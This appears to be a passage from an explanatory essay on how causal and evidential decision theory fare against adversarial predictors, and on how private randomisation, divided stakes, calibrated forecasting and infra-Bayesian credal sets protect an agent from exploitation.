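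Neal therefore thinks forbidding the agent to randomise amounts to forbidding it to use causal decision theory. He suggests the same may be true of the Adversarial Offer but leaves the question open. His reasoning carries over to a person who wavers between the two boxes until time runs out, but not to a program, because the seller can run a copy and count the button presses. It is also doubtful whether people waver as thoroughly as Neal's participant, since simple programs often beat them at rock-paper-scissors.

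One could instead dismiss the scenario as irrelevant because causal decision theory wasn't designed for it. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to complaining that someone has tested a car under water. They reply that their problem closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal decision theorists regard as a point in their theory's favour, and that anyone who wants a theory for predictable agents, such as computer programs, needs one that handles these cases. They add that a seller who can profit from causal agents has a reason to seek them out, whereas a Newcomb predictor does not.

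Solomon offers a more limited defence in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*. A risk-averse causal agent may take the Frustrater's envelope, because it can prefer a certain $40 to an even chance of $100. Solomon accepts that risk aversion cannot solve every problem of this kind. It gives little protection against a very accurate seller, because she can afford to offer a large prize. If she is right 99 per cent of the time, she can put $90 in a $1 box and still make an average of $0.10 per sale. An agent would have to be extremely risk-averse to refuse what looks like at least an even chance of $90 for $1.

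### Choices that undermine themselves

Some causal decision theorists also require an agent's choice to be ratifiable, meaning that the chosen option still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent knows that it will choose that option. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem passes this test.

In the Adversarial Offer, every option fails:

| What the agent knows it will do | Value of box 1 | Value of box 2 | Value of buying neither |
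|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | at least $1.25 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | at least $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Buy neither | at least $1.25 | at least $1.25 | $0 |

If the agent knows that it will buy box 1, for example, it thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the seller foresaw this and put $3 in box 2, so it would rather buy box 2. Refusing is not ratifiable either, because an agent that expects to refuse also expects both boxes to be full. The ratifiability requirement therefore rules out the losing choices but leaves the agent no permissible option.

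A private coin changes this, since choosing each box with probability 1/2 is ratifiable and makes a profit on average. But a theory that depends on the coin yields no recommendation for an agent without one, and the seller can leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the agent will randomise.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies to Oesterheld and Conitzer with a deliberative form of causal decision theory. He thinks their agent evaluates its options with the credences it had before deliberating. On his view, the agent must choose an option that maximises expected utility at the time of choice, when its credences about the prediction already reflect what it is inclined to do.

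If the agent leans towards box 1, it thinks the seller has probably foreseen this, which makes box 2 look better. Leaning towards box 2 has the opposite effect. The agent therefore has reason to keep shifting until it is equally inclined to buy either box. Each box then seems worth at least $0.50, so the agent is not tempted to refuse. According to Schwarz, the agent should remain undecided.

Something must eventually settle which box the agent takes. If the seller cannot predict the result, the agent finds the $3 at least half the time and gains $0.50 or more on average. It then has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday, and it does better than an evidential agent that buys nothing. But an evidential agent that could settle its choice in the same unpredictable way would also buy a box, since it would expect the same gain.

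If the seller can foresee how the indecision ends, there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box. He could also understand someone who said that rationality neither permits nor forbids anything here. In that case, he sees nothing very wrong with paying $0.20 on Monday if the agent expects to foolishly buy a box on Tuesday.

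This is the relevant case for Kosoy's argument, because her predictor knows the agent's program and can work out where it will stop wavering. Under Schwarz's theory, the agent no longer has to buy a losing box, but it has no reason to refuse one either. The intuition that refusing is better must come from something other than the causal formula.

Schwarz thinks a problem by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow is harder for his view. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one and a $100 debt in the one after that.

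Suppose the agent has taken A. If it expects to keep A, it believes that B contains $100, so switching would gain it $40 after the fee. If it expects to switch to B, it believes that B contains $0 and that A contains a debt of $100, so switching is again better by $40. The agent therefore pays to switch, and if the predictor is infallible, it loses $60 for certain. An evidential agent keeps its first box and breaks even. Switching is ratifiable here. Schwarz defends it the way causal decision theorists defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, by arguing that the predictor has given the causal agent a worse box and that switching is then its best option.

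### Choosing the whole policy in advance

The causal agent that pays on Monday would be better off if it could decide about both days at once. It could then evaluate four policies: pay to cancel, buy box 1, buy box 2, or refuse both offers. Paying costs $0.20 and refusing costs nothing, so it would never pay. Under this modification, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT, the agent follows on Tuesday whatever policy it would have committed to on Monday.

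The modification prevents the certain loss but not the expected one. The seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so by the causal formula one of the boxes is still worth at least $0.50. The agent therefore settles on buying it and loses $0.25 on average. The original Adversarial Offer involves only one choice, so choosing a policy there is the same as choosing an act.

If the agent had chosen its policy before Sunday, the policy would have influenced the seller's prediction. Under the causal formula, buying either box would then be worth −$0.25, as it is under the evidential formula, so the agent would refuse. Kosoy's agent could also refuse if it chose its policy before the predictor studied it and its prior allowed for predictors that respond to policies.

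Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this dependence on timing has odd results. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines its brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent must follow the policy it would have committed to at its first decision, it takes one box, because on Thursday its policy could still influence the prediction. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision would come on Saturday and it would take both boxes. They also consider a case where the agent's wife, who shares its bank account, beliefs and decision theory, makes the choice on Monday. The couple still lose $0.20, but neither of them makes more than one choice.

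The agent must also be able to carry out the policy it prefers. Spencer argues that an agent standing outside the two rooms can choose only which one to enter, not what it will do inside. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, discusses how a plan can be rational to choose but not to carry out under some forms of causal decision theory. A theory can remove part of this conflict by valuing present and future acts in the same way, which is enough to satisfy Spencer's principle in the two-room case but not in general.

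Another approach is to reconsider what counts as a cause. *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* presents a trap that catches causal agents who understand causation as physical processes ordered in time, but not those who understand it as constraints on how the parts of a system can vary. If an agent of the second kind counted the seller's prediction as depending on its choice, it would buy neither box. But it would then have to give up the usual causal argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

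Oesterheld and Conitzer mention one repair that keeps this argument, which is to let the agent use several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the worst of them. Otherwise, they think their example is a good reason to abandon the causal approach.

### The case against evidential agents

An evidential agent can refuse the seller's boxes only if its choice is still evidence about the prediction. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that rational deliberation can sometimes remove this connection. If the predictor relied on the agent's inclinations and the agent has already noticed them, its final choice provides no further evidence, and the evidential and causal formulas agree. In the standard bet, an evidential agent in this position would bet against its own inclination. It would win if the predictor had foreseen only the inclination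 and lose if the predictor had foreseen the switch.

Huttegger does not think this always happens. In reply to a similar argument, Ahmed had already argued that the predictor may share the agent's whole way of deliberating, and that the agent finds out where its deliberation leads only by finishing it. Kosoy's predictor foresees the final bet, so an evidential agent that understands this still refuses.

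The older complaint is that evidential agents choose acts because they are good news, even when the acts do no good. Neal adds the example of a conscientious liberal who knows that most conscientious people are conservative, and thinks they will probably make the same decision about whether to vote. Under the evidential formula, the liberal's own vote counts as a sign of high conservative turnout, so the liberal has a reason to stay home even if voting is easy.

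Evidential agents can also pay to restrict their later choices. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, an evidential agent takes both once it has seen what they contain, but beforehand it would pay to commit itself to taking only one. In 2015, Conitzer published a Dutch book against some evidential agents, using the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and cannot remember any earlier waking.

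*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) constructs a game in which an evidential agent foreseeably earns less than a causal one. The agent sees how a coin has landed and announces "up" or "down". A demon that has predicted the agent's plan then guesses how the coin landed. "Up" is clearly best after heads. After tails, an evidential agent says "down", which is then worth 44 units, but giving a different answer for each outcome reveals the coin to the demon. The agent earns 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Under Gallow's version of causal decision theory, the agent always says "up", so the announcement tells the demon nothing about the coin. The average is then 127, mainly because a wrong guess after heads pays 400.

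Weatherson concludes that defenders of evidential decision theory cannot argue for it just by pointing to higher average earnings in Newcomb's problem. If the payoff of 400 were instead below 60, the evidential agent would earn more in this game too, although neither agent would choose differently. The objection has less force against the Adversarial Offer. Weatherson's evidential agent gains less than it might have, whereas the causal agent buys a box it expects to regret buying, when it could have kept its dollar.

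## What a private coin or a divided stake can guarantee

Suppose the predictor offers the standard bet 1,000 times and always has questions of both kinds to choose from. An agent with a deterministic policy that always bets can lose $1,000. An agent that tosses a fair private coin after hearing each question wins $1.10 or loses $1 with equal probability, whichever answer is right. Whatever the predictor does, this agent expects to gain $0.05 a round, or $50 in all.

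The $50 is an average. A single round has a standard deviation of $1.05, so the total over 1,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 1.05 × √1000, or about $33. The agent therefore has about a 7 per cent chance of losing money overall. Over 10,000 rounds, that chance is about one in a million.

The coin has to be close to fair. If it makes the agent bet yes with probability 1/2 + b, a predictor that knows this will ask only questions whose answer is no. The agent's expected gain per round is then

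2.1 × (1/2 − b) − 1 = 0.05 − 2.1b

This is negative if b is above about 0.024, so the agent loses money on average if its coin lands on one side more than about 52.4% of the time. With a 55–45 coin, the average loss is $55 over 1,000 rounds. Keeping the bias secret helps only for a while, because the predictor can estimate it from the agent's past bets.

### Doing almost as well as the best fixed bet

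The coin's guarantee is a simple case of a general result about regret. An agent's regret is how much worse it did than whichever fixed strategy in a comparison class turned out best. Suppose the class contains only "always yes" and "always no". An adversary can make any deterministic yes-or-no forecaster wrong in every round, as happened to the agent that used Laplace's rule. But one of the two constant forecasts is right in each round, so the better of them is wrong at most half the time and would have earned at least $50 over 1,000 standard bets. An agent that lost $1,000 on those bets therefore has a regret of at least $1,050.

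Regret is calculated in hindsight with the answers held fixed, which makes the constant strategies look better than they are. An agent that had bet yes every time would have been asked different questions and lost every bet. Low regret therefore doesn't mean that the agent did as well as it could have against a predictor that responds to its policy. It is still useful here, because the better of the two constant bets would always have made a profit on the questions the predictor actually asked.

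The randomised weighted majority algorithm, which picks each answer with a probability equal to its share of the experts' weight, keeps regret low against any sequence of answers. In its general form, each of the n experts starts with a weight of 1, and each mistake multiplies an expert's weight by a penalty β below 1, not necessarily 1/2. Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, proves its guarantee by following the total weight:

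1. Let F be the share of the weight on the wrong answer in some round. F is also the algorithm's probability of making a mistake in that round.
2. The penalty multiplies the total weight by 1 − (1 − β)F, which is at most e^(−(1 − β)F).
3. Adding F over all the rounds gives the expected number of mistakes, E[M]. The final weight is therefore at most n × e^(−(1 − β)E[M]).
4. If the best expert made m mistakes, that expert alone still has a weight of β^m, so the total cannot be smaller than this.

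Combining the last two steps and taking logarithms gives

E[M] ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln n) / (1 − β)

A mild penalty brings the multiple of m close to 1 but makes the algorithm slower to reduce the influence of bad experts. Setting 1 − β to roughly √(ln n / T) balances these effects over T rounds and gives an expected regret of order √(T ln n). Because this grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round tends to zero.

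With "always yes" and "always no" as its experts and β = 0.95, the algorithm makes at most 527 mistakes on average in 1,000 rounds if the answers are evenly divided. In this worst case, the agent loses about $6. If 700 of the answers are yes, the algorithm makes at most 322 mistakes on average and earns at least $424, while a fair coin would still earn only $50. The agent can therefore profit from a careless opponent while risking very little against a perfect one.

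All this holds only if the correct answer does not depend on how the coin lands. Otherwise, F would not be the probability of a mistake. The predictor may know the agent's program, the current weights and every earlier toss. But if it could see the next toss before choosing a question, it would again win all 1,000 rounds. The agent should therefore toss the coin only after hearing the question.

### Forecasts that an adversary cannot discredit

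Statisticians found the same divide between deterministic and randomised methods when they studied calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 70 per cent, and likewise for every other forecast. Philip Dawid and David Oakes showed in the 1980s that no deterministic method can achieve this for every sequence of weather. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

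Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give an especially simple method. The forecaster uses a grid of possible forecasts, such as 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent. For each forecast x, it records the gap

G(x) = (rainy days after forecast x) − x × (all days after forecast x)

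If some forecast has a gap of zero, the forecaster announces that forecast. Otherwise, the forecaster finds two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has a positive gap and the higher a negative one, and announces one of them at random.

Suppose the forecaster has announced 50 per cent on 20 days, 13 of them rainy, and 60 per cent on another 20 days, 11 of them rainy. It rained on 3 more days than expected in the first group and 1 fewer in the second, so the gaps are +3 and −1. The forecaster should now announce 50 per cent with probability 1/4 and 60 per cent with probability 3/4, because the gaps weighted by these probabilities cancel. Rain would worsen the record of the 50 per cent forecast and improve that of the 60 per cent forecast, and a dry day would do the reverse. On average, the two effects almost balance. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the method improves the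 past record without predicting anything about tomorrow.

Calibrated forecasts would protect an agent that bets on the likelier answer. Each bet would earn, on average, about its expected value under the forecast, which in the standard bet is always at least $0.05. If the average calibration error is e, the agent's average gain is at least 0.05 − 2.1e dollars. A version of the method on a grid of N steps keeps the long-run error to at most 1/(2N), so with steps of two percentage points the agent gains at least $0.029 a round on average in the long run. The agent that used Laplace's rule lacked this protection, because the answer was no whenever its credence in yes was exactly 1/2.

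A weaker kind of calibration needs no randomness. The ordinary test assesses forecasts of 69.9 and 70 per cent separately, so Foster and Hart smooth it by grouping nearby forecasts, with weights that change gradually from one forecast to the next. They prove that a deterministic method can pass this test, which they call continuous calibration, whatever the weather, even if an adversary sees each forecast before deciding whether it will rain. A randomised forecaster loses its guarantee if the adversary learns which forecast it has drawn.

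The Laplace agent's forecasts pass the smoothed test on the sequence that ruined it, because they approach 1/2 and half the answers are yes. The agent lost because it moved its whole dollar from one side to the other whenever its credence crossed 1/2, and the smoothed test doesn't distinguish forecasts just above 1/2 from those just below it. Foster and Hart's weaker guarantee is enough only for someone whose actions change gradually with the forecast.

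*Defensive forecasting*, a line of work in probability theory, proves that a forecaster can always prevent a gambler's capital from growing if the number of tickets the gambler buys varies continuously with the price. The gambler first announces how many tickets, S(p), it will buy at each possible price p, with negative numbers for sales. The forecaster then names the price. Each ticket pays $1 if the answer is yes, so the gambler gains S(p) × (1 − p) if the answer is yes and −S(p) × p if it is no. Because S is continuous, it must be zero at some price, positive at every price or negative at every price. If S is zero at some price, the forecaster names that price and no tickets change hands. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster names a price of $1, at which a buyer cannot gain. If S is negative everywhere, it names a price of zero, at which a seller cannot gain.

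A gambler that buys one ticket at any price below $0.50 and sells one at any other price escapes this argument, because S jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through zero. Together with an adversary who controls the answers, it could make at least $0.50 a round. The forecaster can counter this by randomising. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives the randomised method from the continuous one by averaging the gambler's moves over small random changes in price. The average purchase then changes gradually as the intended price rises, instead of jumping. For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster needs to randomise between at most two prices.

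### Dividing the stake

The agent can remove the jump from its behaviour by dividing its stake. If it bets $0.50 on yes and $0.50 on no, it wins $0.55 on one side and loses $0.50 on the other, a certain gain of $0.05 per round, or $50 over 1,000 rounds. In effect, the agent has made a Dutch book against the predictor, since a $1 ticket on each side would cost $2 and pay $2.10.

If the agent puts a fraction f of its dollar on yes and the rest on no, it gains 2.1f − 1 if the answer is yes and 2.1(1 − f) − 1 if it is no. These are also the expected gains from betting the whole dollar on the side chosen by a coin that selects yes with probability f. Dividing the stake gives the same protection as the coin without the variance, even if the predictor knows f exactly.

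An agent that values only expected dollars has no more reason to divide its stake than to toss a coin. But a risk-averse agent may prefer to divide its stake, even if it maximises ordinary expected utility.

Suppose the agent's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that doubling its wealth is always worth the same amount to it. Let it stake everything in each round, with a fraction f on yes. Its wealth is multiplied by 2.1f if the answer is yes and by 2.1(1 − f) if it is no. If its credence in yes is p, it maximises

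p ln(2.1f) + (1 − p) ln(2.1(1 − f))

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/f = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = p, and the agent divides its wealth in proportion to its credences. It has no reason to keep money back, since splitting it evenly would earn 5 per cent for certain.

Now give this agent $100, Laplace's rule and the alternating answers that cost the all-or-nothing agent a dollar in every round.

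| Round | Credence in yes | Answer | Share of wealth on the right answer | Wealth after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | no | 1/2 | $105.00 |
| 2 | 1/3 | yes | 1/3 | $73.50 |
| 3 | 1/2 | no | 1/2 | $77.18 |
| 4 | 2/5 | yes | 2/5 | $64.83 |
| 5 | 1/2 | no | 1/2 | $68.07 |
| 6 | 3/7 | yes | 3/7 | $61.26 |
| 7 | 1/2 | no | 1/2 | $64.32 |
| 8 | 4/9 | yes | 4/9 | $60.04 |

After eight rounds, the agent has about 60 per cent of its original wealth. It then starts to recover because, as its credences approach 1/2, its losses in the even-numbered rounds shrink below the 5 per cent it gains in the odd-numbered ones. By round 31 it has more than $100 again, and after 100 rounds it has about $1,640.

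The predictor could not have done more damage with a different sequence. After n rounds, k of them with the answer yes, the agent's wealth is its original wealth multiplied by

2.1ⁿ / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of n. This is smallest when the answers are as evenly divided as possible, which the alternating sequence ensures at every stage. Whatever the predictor asks, the agent therefore never has less than about $60, and its wealth eventually grows without limit. The agent is deterministic and Bayesian, its prior leaves out the predictor, and the predictor knows its every move. The exploit fails because the agent doesn't have to make all-or-nothing choices.

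The formula also limits regret, because the agent's wealth is never less than 1/(n + 1) of what the best fixed division would have produced in hindsight. This factor shrinks slowly compared with the growth of 5 per cent a round from an even split. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt describes the general principle that a forecaster allowed to answer with probabilities can guarantee low regret against any data without randomising. If the forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, ordinary Bayesian updating achieves this.

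This protection depends on the size of the bets. An agent with logarithmic utility is nearly indifferent to risk when its stake is a tiny part of its wealth. If it can stake only $1 a round and its credence in yes is 0.6, it puts the whole dollar on yes whenever it has more than $5.20. A Laplace agent that started with $1,000 would lose about $310 on the alternating sequence before it began to divide its stake in the even-numbered rounds.

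The predictor can also forbid the agent to divide its stake, as the rules of the standard bet do. Some choices cannot be divided anyway. For example, the buyer in the Adversarial Offer may take only one box, and a traveller cannot go to two cities at once.

### Unpredictable to whom?

A deterministic agent without a private coin can imitate having one. It might look up a distant digit of π each time it hears a question, and bet yes if the digit is even. These digits have no known pattern that would let a predictor guess them without computing them. A predictor that lacks the time to compute them would win about half its bets, so the agent would gain about $0.05 a round.

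Logical induction is a theory of belief built on this kind of limit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and revises those probabilities over time. The paper treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Its criterion is, roughly, that no trader with limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits if an efficient program computes its trades. "Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days passed.

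They present an algorithm that satisfies this criterion. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a particular digit is 7. If its prices stayed far from 10 per cent, a simple trader could keep buying or selling shares in such claims at a profit.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weaker ban on Dutch books, because it excludes only those that an efficient program could construct. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) adapts the idea to forecasting a sequence of observations and notes that this is close to defensive forecasting. For any countable collection of gamblers whose bets depend continuously on the forecasts, there is a forecaster against which no gambler with a finite budget can make an infinite profit.

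These guarantees are weaker than the coin's. They allow the traders a finite profit, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm may converge very slowly and does not make decisions. If an agent took its credences from the algorithm and bet everything on the likelier answer, it could still lose to a predictor that had enough time to run the algorithm and see which side of 1/2 each credence would fall on. Digits of π also offer no protection against a predictor that can run the agent's program, because the predictor can look up the same digits.

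A person may also be unable to tell a private coin from an imitation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) calls a coin "pseudo-random" if the agent can find no pattern in it beyond its bias, although Death knows how it will land. In the paper's version of the story, a traveller pays $1 to flee to Aleppo but nothing to stay in Damascus. A causal agent that thinks this through ends up with a credence of 0.5005 that it will stay. If it then decides with a pseudo-random coin of that bias, it always dies, and it also loses the $1 whenever the coin sends it to Aleppo.

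### Sellers who punish randomising

A fair private coin is safe in the standard bet because the payoffs depend only on the bet and the answer. If the predictor foresees the toss, the worst it can do is withdraw the offer, and the agent then neither gains nor loses. In other problems, the predictor can penalise the toss itself.

In Nozick's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who lets a random event decide. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Neal finds this rule as odd as one that leaves the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. That is a reasonable complaint about a puzzle meant to test how people choose. It has less force against a seller who wants the agent's money, because coin tosses would ruin her profits and she has reason to penalise them.

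Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several ways the seller in the Adversarial Offer could deal with a buyer who has a private coin. A causal buyer is willing to toss the coin only if the two boxes seem equally good, so the seller could prevent the toss by adding a cent to one box.

A predictor who leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss can lose the sale. A causal buyer who thinks she has probably predicted a toss will expect both boxes to be empty and keep the dollar.

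The seller can overcome that suspicion with a larger prize. Suppose the buyer has a credence of 0.9 that both boxes are empty. The buyer's probabilities that each box contains money then add up to at least 0.1, so one of them is at least 0.05. With a prize of $21, the buyer expects that box to return at least $1.05 on average, and so pays $1 for it. The seller profits on average if she correctly predicts definite choices more than about 95 per cent of the time.

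Oesterheld and Conitzer's simplest scheme makes randomising a bad choice by the causal formula itself. The seller watches for signs of randomising, such as the buyer taking out a coin or the brain activity of someone silently reciting a counting rhyme. If she sees any, she empties both boxes. Tossing the coin now causes the buyer to lose about $1, so a causal buyer refuses to toss it and buys one of the boxes outright, as in the original problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting a toss is harder than predicting a choice. An evidential buyer facing the same seller buys nothing.

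### A copy with the same coin

A predictor might also predict the toss by simulating it. Neal points out that an accurate simulation of a person's thoughts would have to include the person's surroundings, perhaps even the coins they flip. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent, sees which way the copy bets and asks a question with the opposite answer. If the copy's coin lands independently of the agent's, the agent gains $0.05 on average. If the two coins always match, the agent loses every time. The predictor profits on average if they match more than about 52.4 per cent of the time, the same accuracy it needs with any other method of prediction.

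Such copies have a second use in decision theory, because an agent that knows about them may wonder whether it is one. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent with a credence of 1/2 that it is the predictor's simulation should take one box, because if it is the simulation, that choice causes the real agent to find the million. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prove that under certain conditions, a causal agent with suitable beliefs about which copy it is can endorse the policy it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

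One of their conditions is that the copies randomise independently, and they show that it is necessary. In the standard bet, the best policy with independent coins is to toss a fair one, and the causal agent endorses it. But if the coins always match, the best policy is to abstain. Suppose the agent expects to abstain, and the predictor asks either kind of question equally often when the copy abstains. If the agent is the copy, placing a bet changes nothing, because the real agent will abstain anyway. If it is the real agent, the copy has already abstained and a bet is worth $0.05. With a credence of 1/2 in each, the agent values a bet at $0.025, so it bets instead of abstaining.

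### Paying for a coin: "Dicing with Death"

The causal and evidential formulas differ more sharply when the agent has to pay for the coin, which so far has been free. The philosopher Arif Ahmed showed this in 2014 with a case based on Death in Damascus, a story Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. In the original, Death has already written down the city, Damascus or Aleppo, where he expects to find a traveller. The traveller survives only by being in the other city. In Ahmed's "Dicing with Death", a merchant offers to toss a coin, for a small fee, to decide where the traveller goes. Death can foresee whether the traveller will accept, but not how the coin will land.

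Soares and Levinstein value the traveller's life at $1,000 and price the coin toss at $1. Under the evidential formula, either city is worth nothing, because Death will be there, and buying the toss is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. Under the causal formula, staying is worth $1,000p and leaving for Aleppo is worth $1,000(1 − p), where p is the traveller's credence that Death is in Aleppo. At least one of these is $500 or more. The toss is worth $499 for every p, the average of the two minus the $1 fee, so a causal agent never buys it. Soares and Levinstein doubt that even committed defenders of the causal theory would refuse the coin in practice.

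*Death in Damascus* adds a side bet much like Demski's, a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the traveller survives. A causal agent buys the ticket and then sells it back for a cent. The ticket is worth $5.50 to a traveller who lets a private coin decide, but the causal formula uses the coin's chance of survival even for travellers who choose without one.

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts the arithmetic but defends the refusal. A traveller could toss their own coin for free, or deliberate until the two cities seem equally good and then choose on a whim. Lu also doubts that Death could predict the result. Statistics about the traveller's past would be a poor guide to a unique encounter, and a simulation of the traveller's reasoning would only get as far as finding the two cities equally good. Like Neal's similar defence, this may work for people but not for programs.

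Lu then compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99 per cent of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. In the first penalty, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements until the last moment, so using the gadget is clearly sensible. In the second, the goalkeeper picks a side as soon as the kicker walks onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then scar the kicker without helping, and that people want the coin in Ahmed's case only because they confuse that case with the first penalty.

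The second goalkeeper is hard to take seriously, which may explain why the gadget seems pointless. If his record does apply to this kick, kickers who choose a side themselves score about once in a hundred attempts, while those who use the gadget score about half the time. Lu concedes that causal agents will do badly if the problem is genuine and they cannot randomise for free, but blames their situation. On this view, rationality requires only that they do the best they can in that situation.

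Schwarz's reply, also titled *Dicing with death*, separates four cases. In each, the causal agent deliberates until it is completely undecided between the cities, and something other than its deliberation settles where it goes. Survival is worth 10 and the fee is d.

| What Death can predict | Causal agent's average payoff | Evidential agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
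| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal agent does better in the first two cases because it is unpredictable without paying, but an evidential agent that could settle its choice in the same way would also do better. The third case includes Ahmed's story and situations where a predictor can run the agent's program but cannot foresee the result of a private coin toss.

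Schwarz doubts that the causal theory recommends indecision in the third case. An undecided agent is certain to meet Death, so every definite option looks better than remaining undecided. But an agent that is sure it will buy the coin expects Death to be equally likely to be in either city, so it would rather choose a city without the coin and save the fee. No choice or state of indecision is therefore stable. Schwarz suggests that the theory might give no recommendation here, or that it might need a further rule for choosing among unstable options. If that rule ranks each state by the expected utility of being in it, buying the coin ranks highest.

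He also tests the intuition in favour of the coin by supposing that the agent must lose both arms to use it. An agent that was fairly sure it would use the coin might well think it better to go straight to Aleppo, since Death would then probably not have predicted that. But an agent that predictably reasoned this way would find Death waiting in Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, by contrast, treats this kind of instability as fascinating but not a problem for the causal theory.

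The standard bet produces the same disagreement if the coin costs a cent a toss. Betting by coin toss is then worth $0.04 a round on average, after paying for the toss. An evidential agent that believes the predictor works pays for the coin and earns an average of $40 over 1,000 rounds. A causal agent always thinks one of the two bets is worth at least $0.05 without the coin, so it doesn't pay for the toss and can lose $1,000 over the same number of rounds.

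## Reasoning with sets of probabilities

Kosoy devised her argument to support a different kind of agent, one that doesn't need a single credence for every proposition. She first called the approach quasi-Bayesianism, and later developed it with Alex Appel as infra-Bayesianism. The agent may describe its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, and it judges each policy by the distribution under which that policy does worst. It can therefore refuse both sides of a bet, and if it has a private coin, it can strictly prefer tossing it to making any definite choice.

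### Credal sets and maximin

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members and includes its boundary. For a yes-or-no question, it is an interval of credences, such as 0.4 to 0.6. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) traces the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi.

The maximin rule chooses the policy π whose worst expected utility over the credal set C is highest:

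maximise over π: min { E_P[U(π)] : P in C }

If C has only one member, the rule is ordinary expected utility maximisation. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preferences. Their axioms allow an agent that is indifferent between two options to prefer a mixture of them, which expected utility theory forbids.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with Daniel Ellsberg's urns. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on either colour from the first urn above the same bet on the second. No prior can explain this, because the credences in red and black add up to 1 for each urn, so the two bets on each urn must be worth $100 in total. A credal set explains the preference if it allows the probability of red in the second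 urn to be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet on either colour from that urn is then worth $40 in the worst case, while a bet on either colour from the first urn is worth $50.

Suppose the agent's credences in yes run from a to b in the standard bet. In the worst case, betting yes is worth 2.1a − 1 and betting no is worth 2.1(1 − b) − 1. The agent abstains if both values are negative, which requires a to be below 0.476 and b to be above 0.524. An interval from 0.47 to 0.53 meets both conditions, which no single credence can do.

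### The two-question game with a credal set

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb gives Bob's two-question game to an infra-Bayesian agent called Ingrid. She agrees with Bob that the four combinations of answers are equally likely, but she doesn't assign probabilities to the ways the predictor might select a question. Instead, her credal set contains a distribution for each way. In some of these distributions the predictor always asks question 1 or picks at random, and in others it looks at the answers first.

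| Ingrid's plan | Least favourable way of selecting questions | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on either question | Ask one that she would get wrong, if there is one | −$0.475 |
| Bet on only one of the questions | Ask that question only when her bet would lose | −$0.50 |
| Abstain on both | Any | $0 |
| Toss a private fair coin | Any | +$0.05 |

Ingrid abstains if she has no coin. She still abstains if she waits to hear the question and then updates every member of the set, because her credences in yes then range from 0 to 1.

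Ingrid keeps the independence assumption in every member of her set. If she were certain of any one member, she would find a bet worth at least $0.05, just as Bob does. But no definite plan is good under every member, because a bet that is good under one is bad under another. Choosing the plan first and then finding the worst member therefore gives $0, whereas finding the best plan for each member first and then taking the worst of those results gives $0.05.

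A private coin removes this difference, as John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees. Letting the coin choose the bet has an expected value of $0.05 under every probability function in Ingrid's set, so she strictly prefers it to abstaining and to any definite bet.

This holds only if the coin is hidden from the predictor. If the predictor might foresee the toss, Ingrid's set must also contain distributions in which the choice of question depends on how the coin lands. Under the worst of these, the coin is worth −$0.475, so she abstains again.

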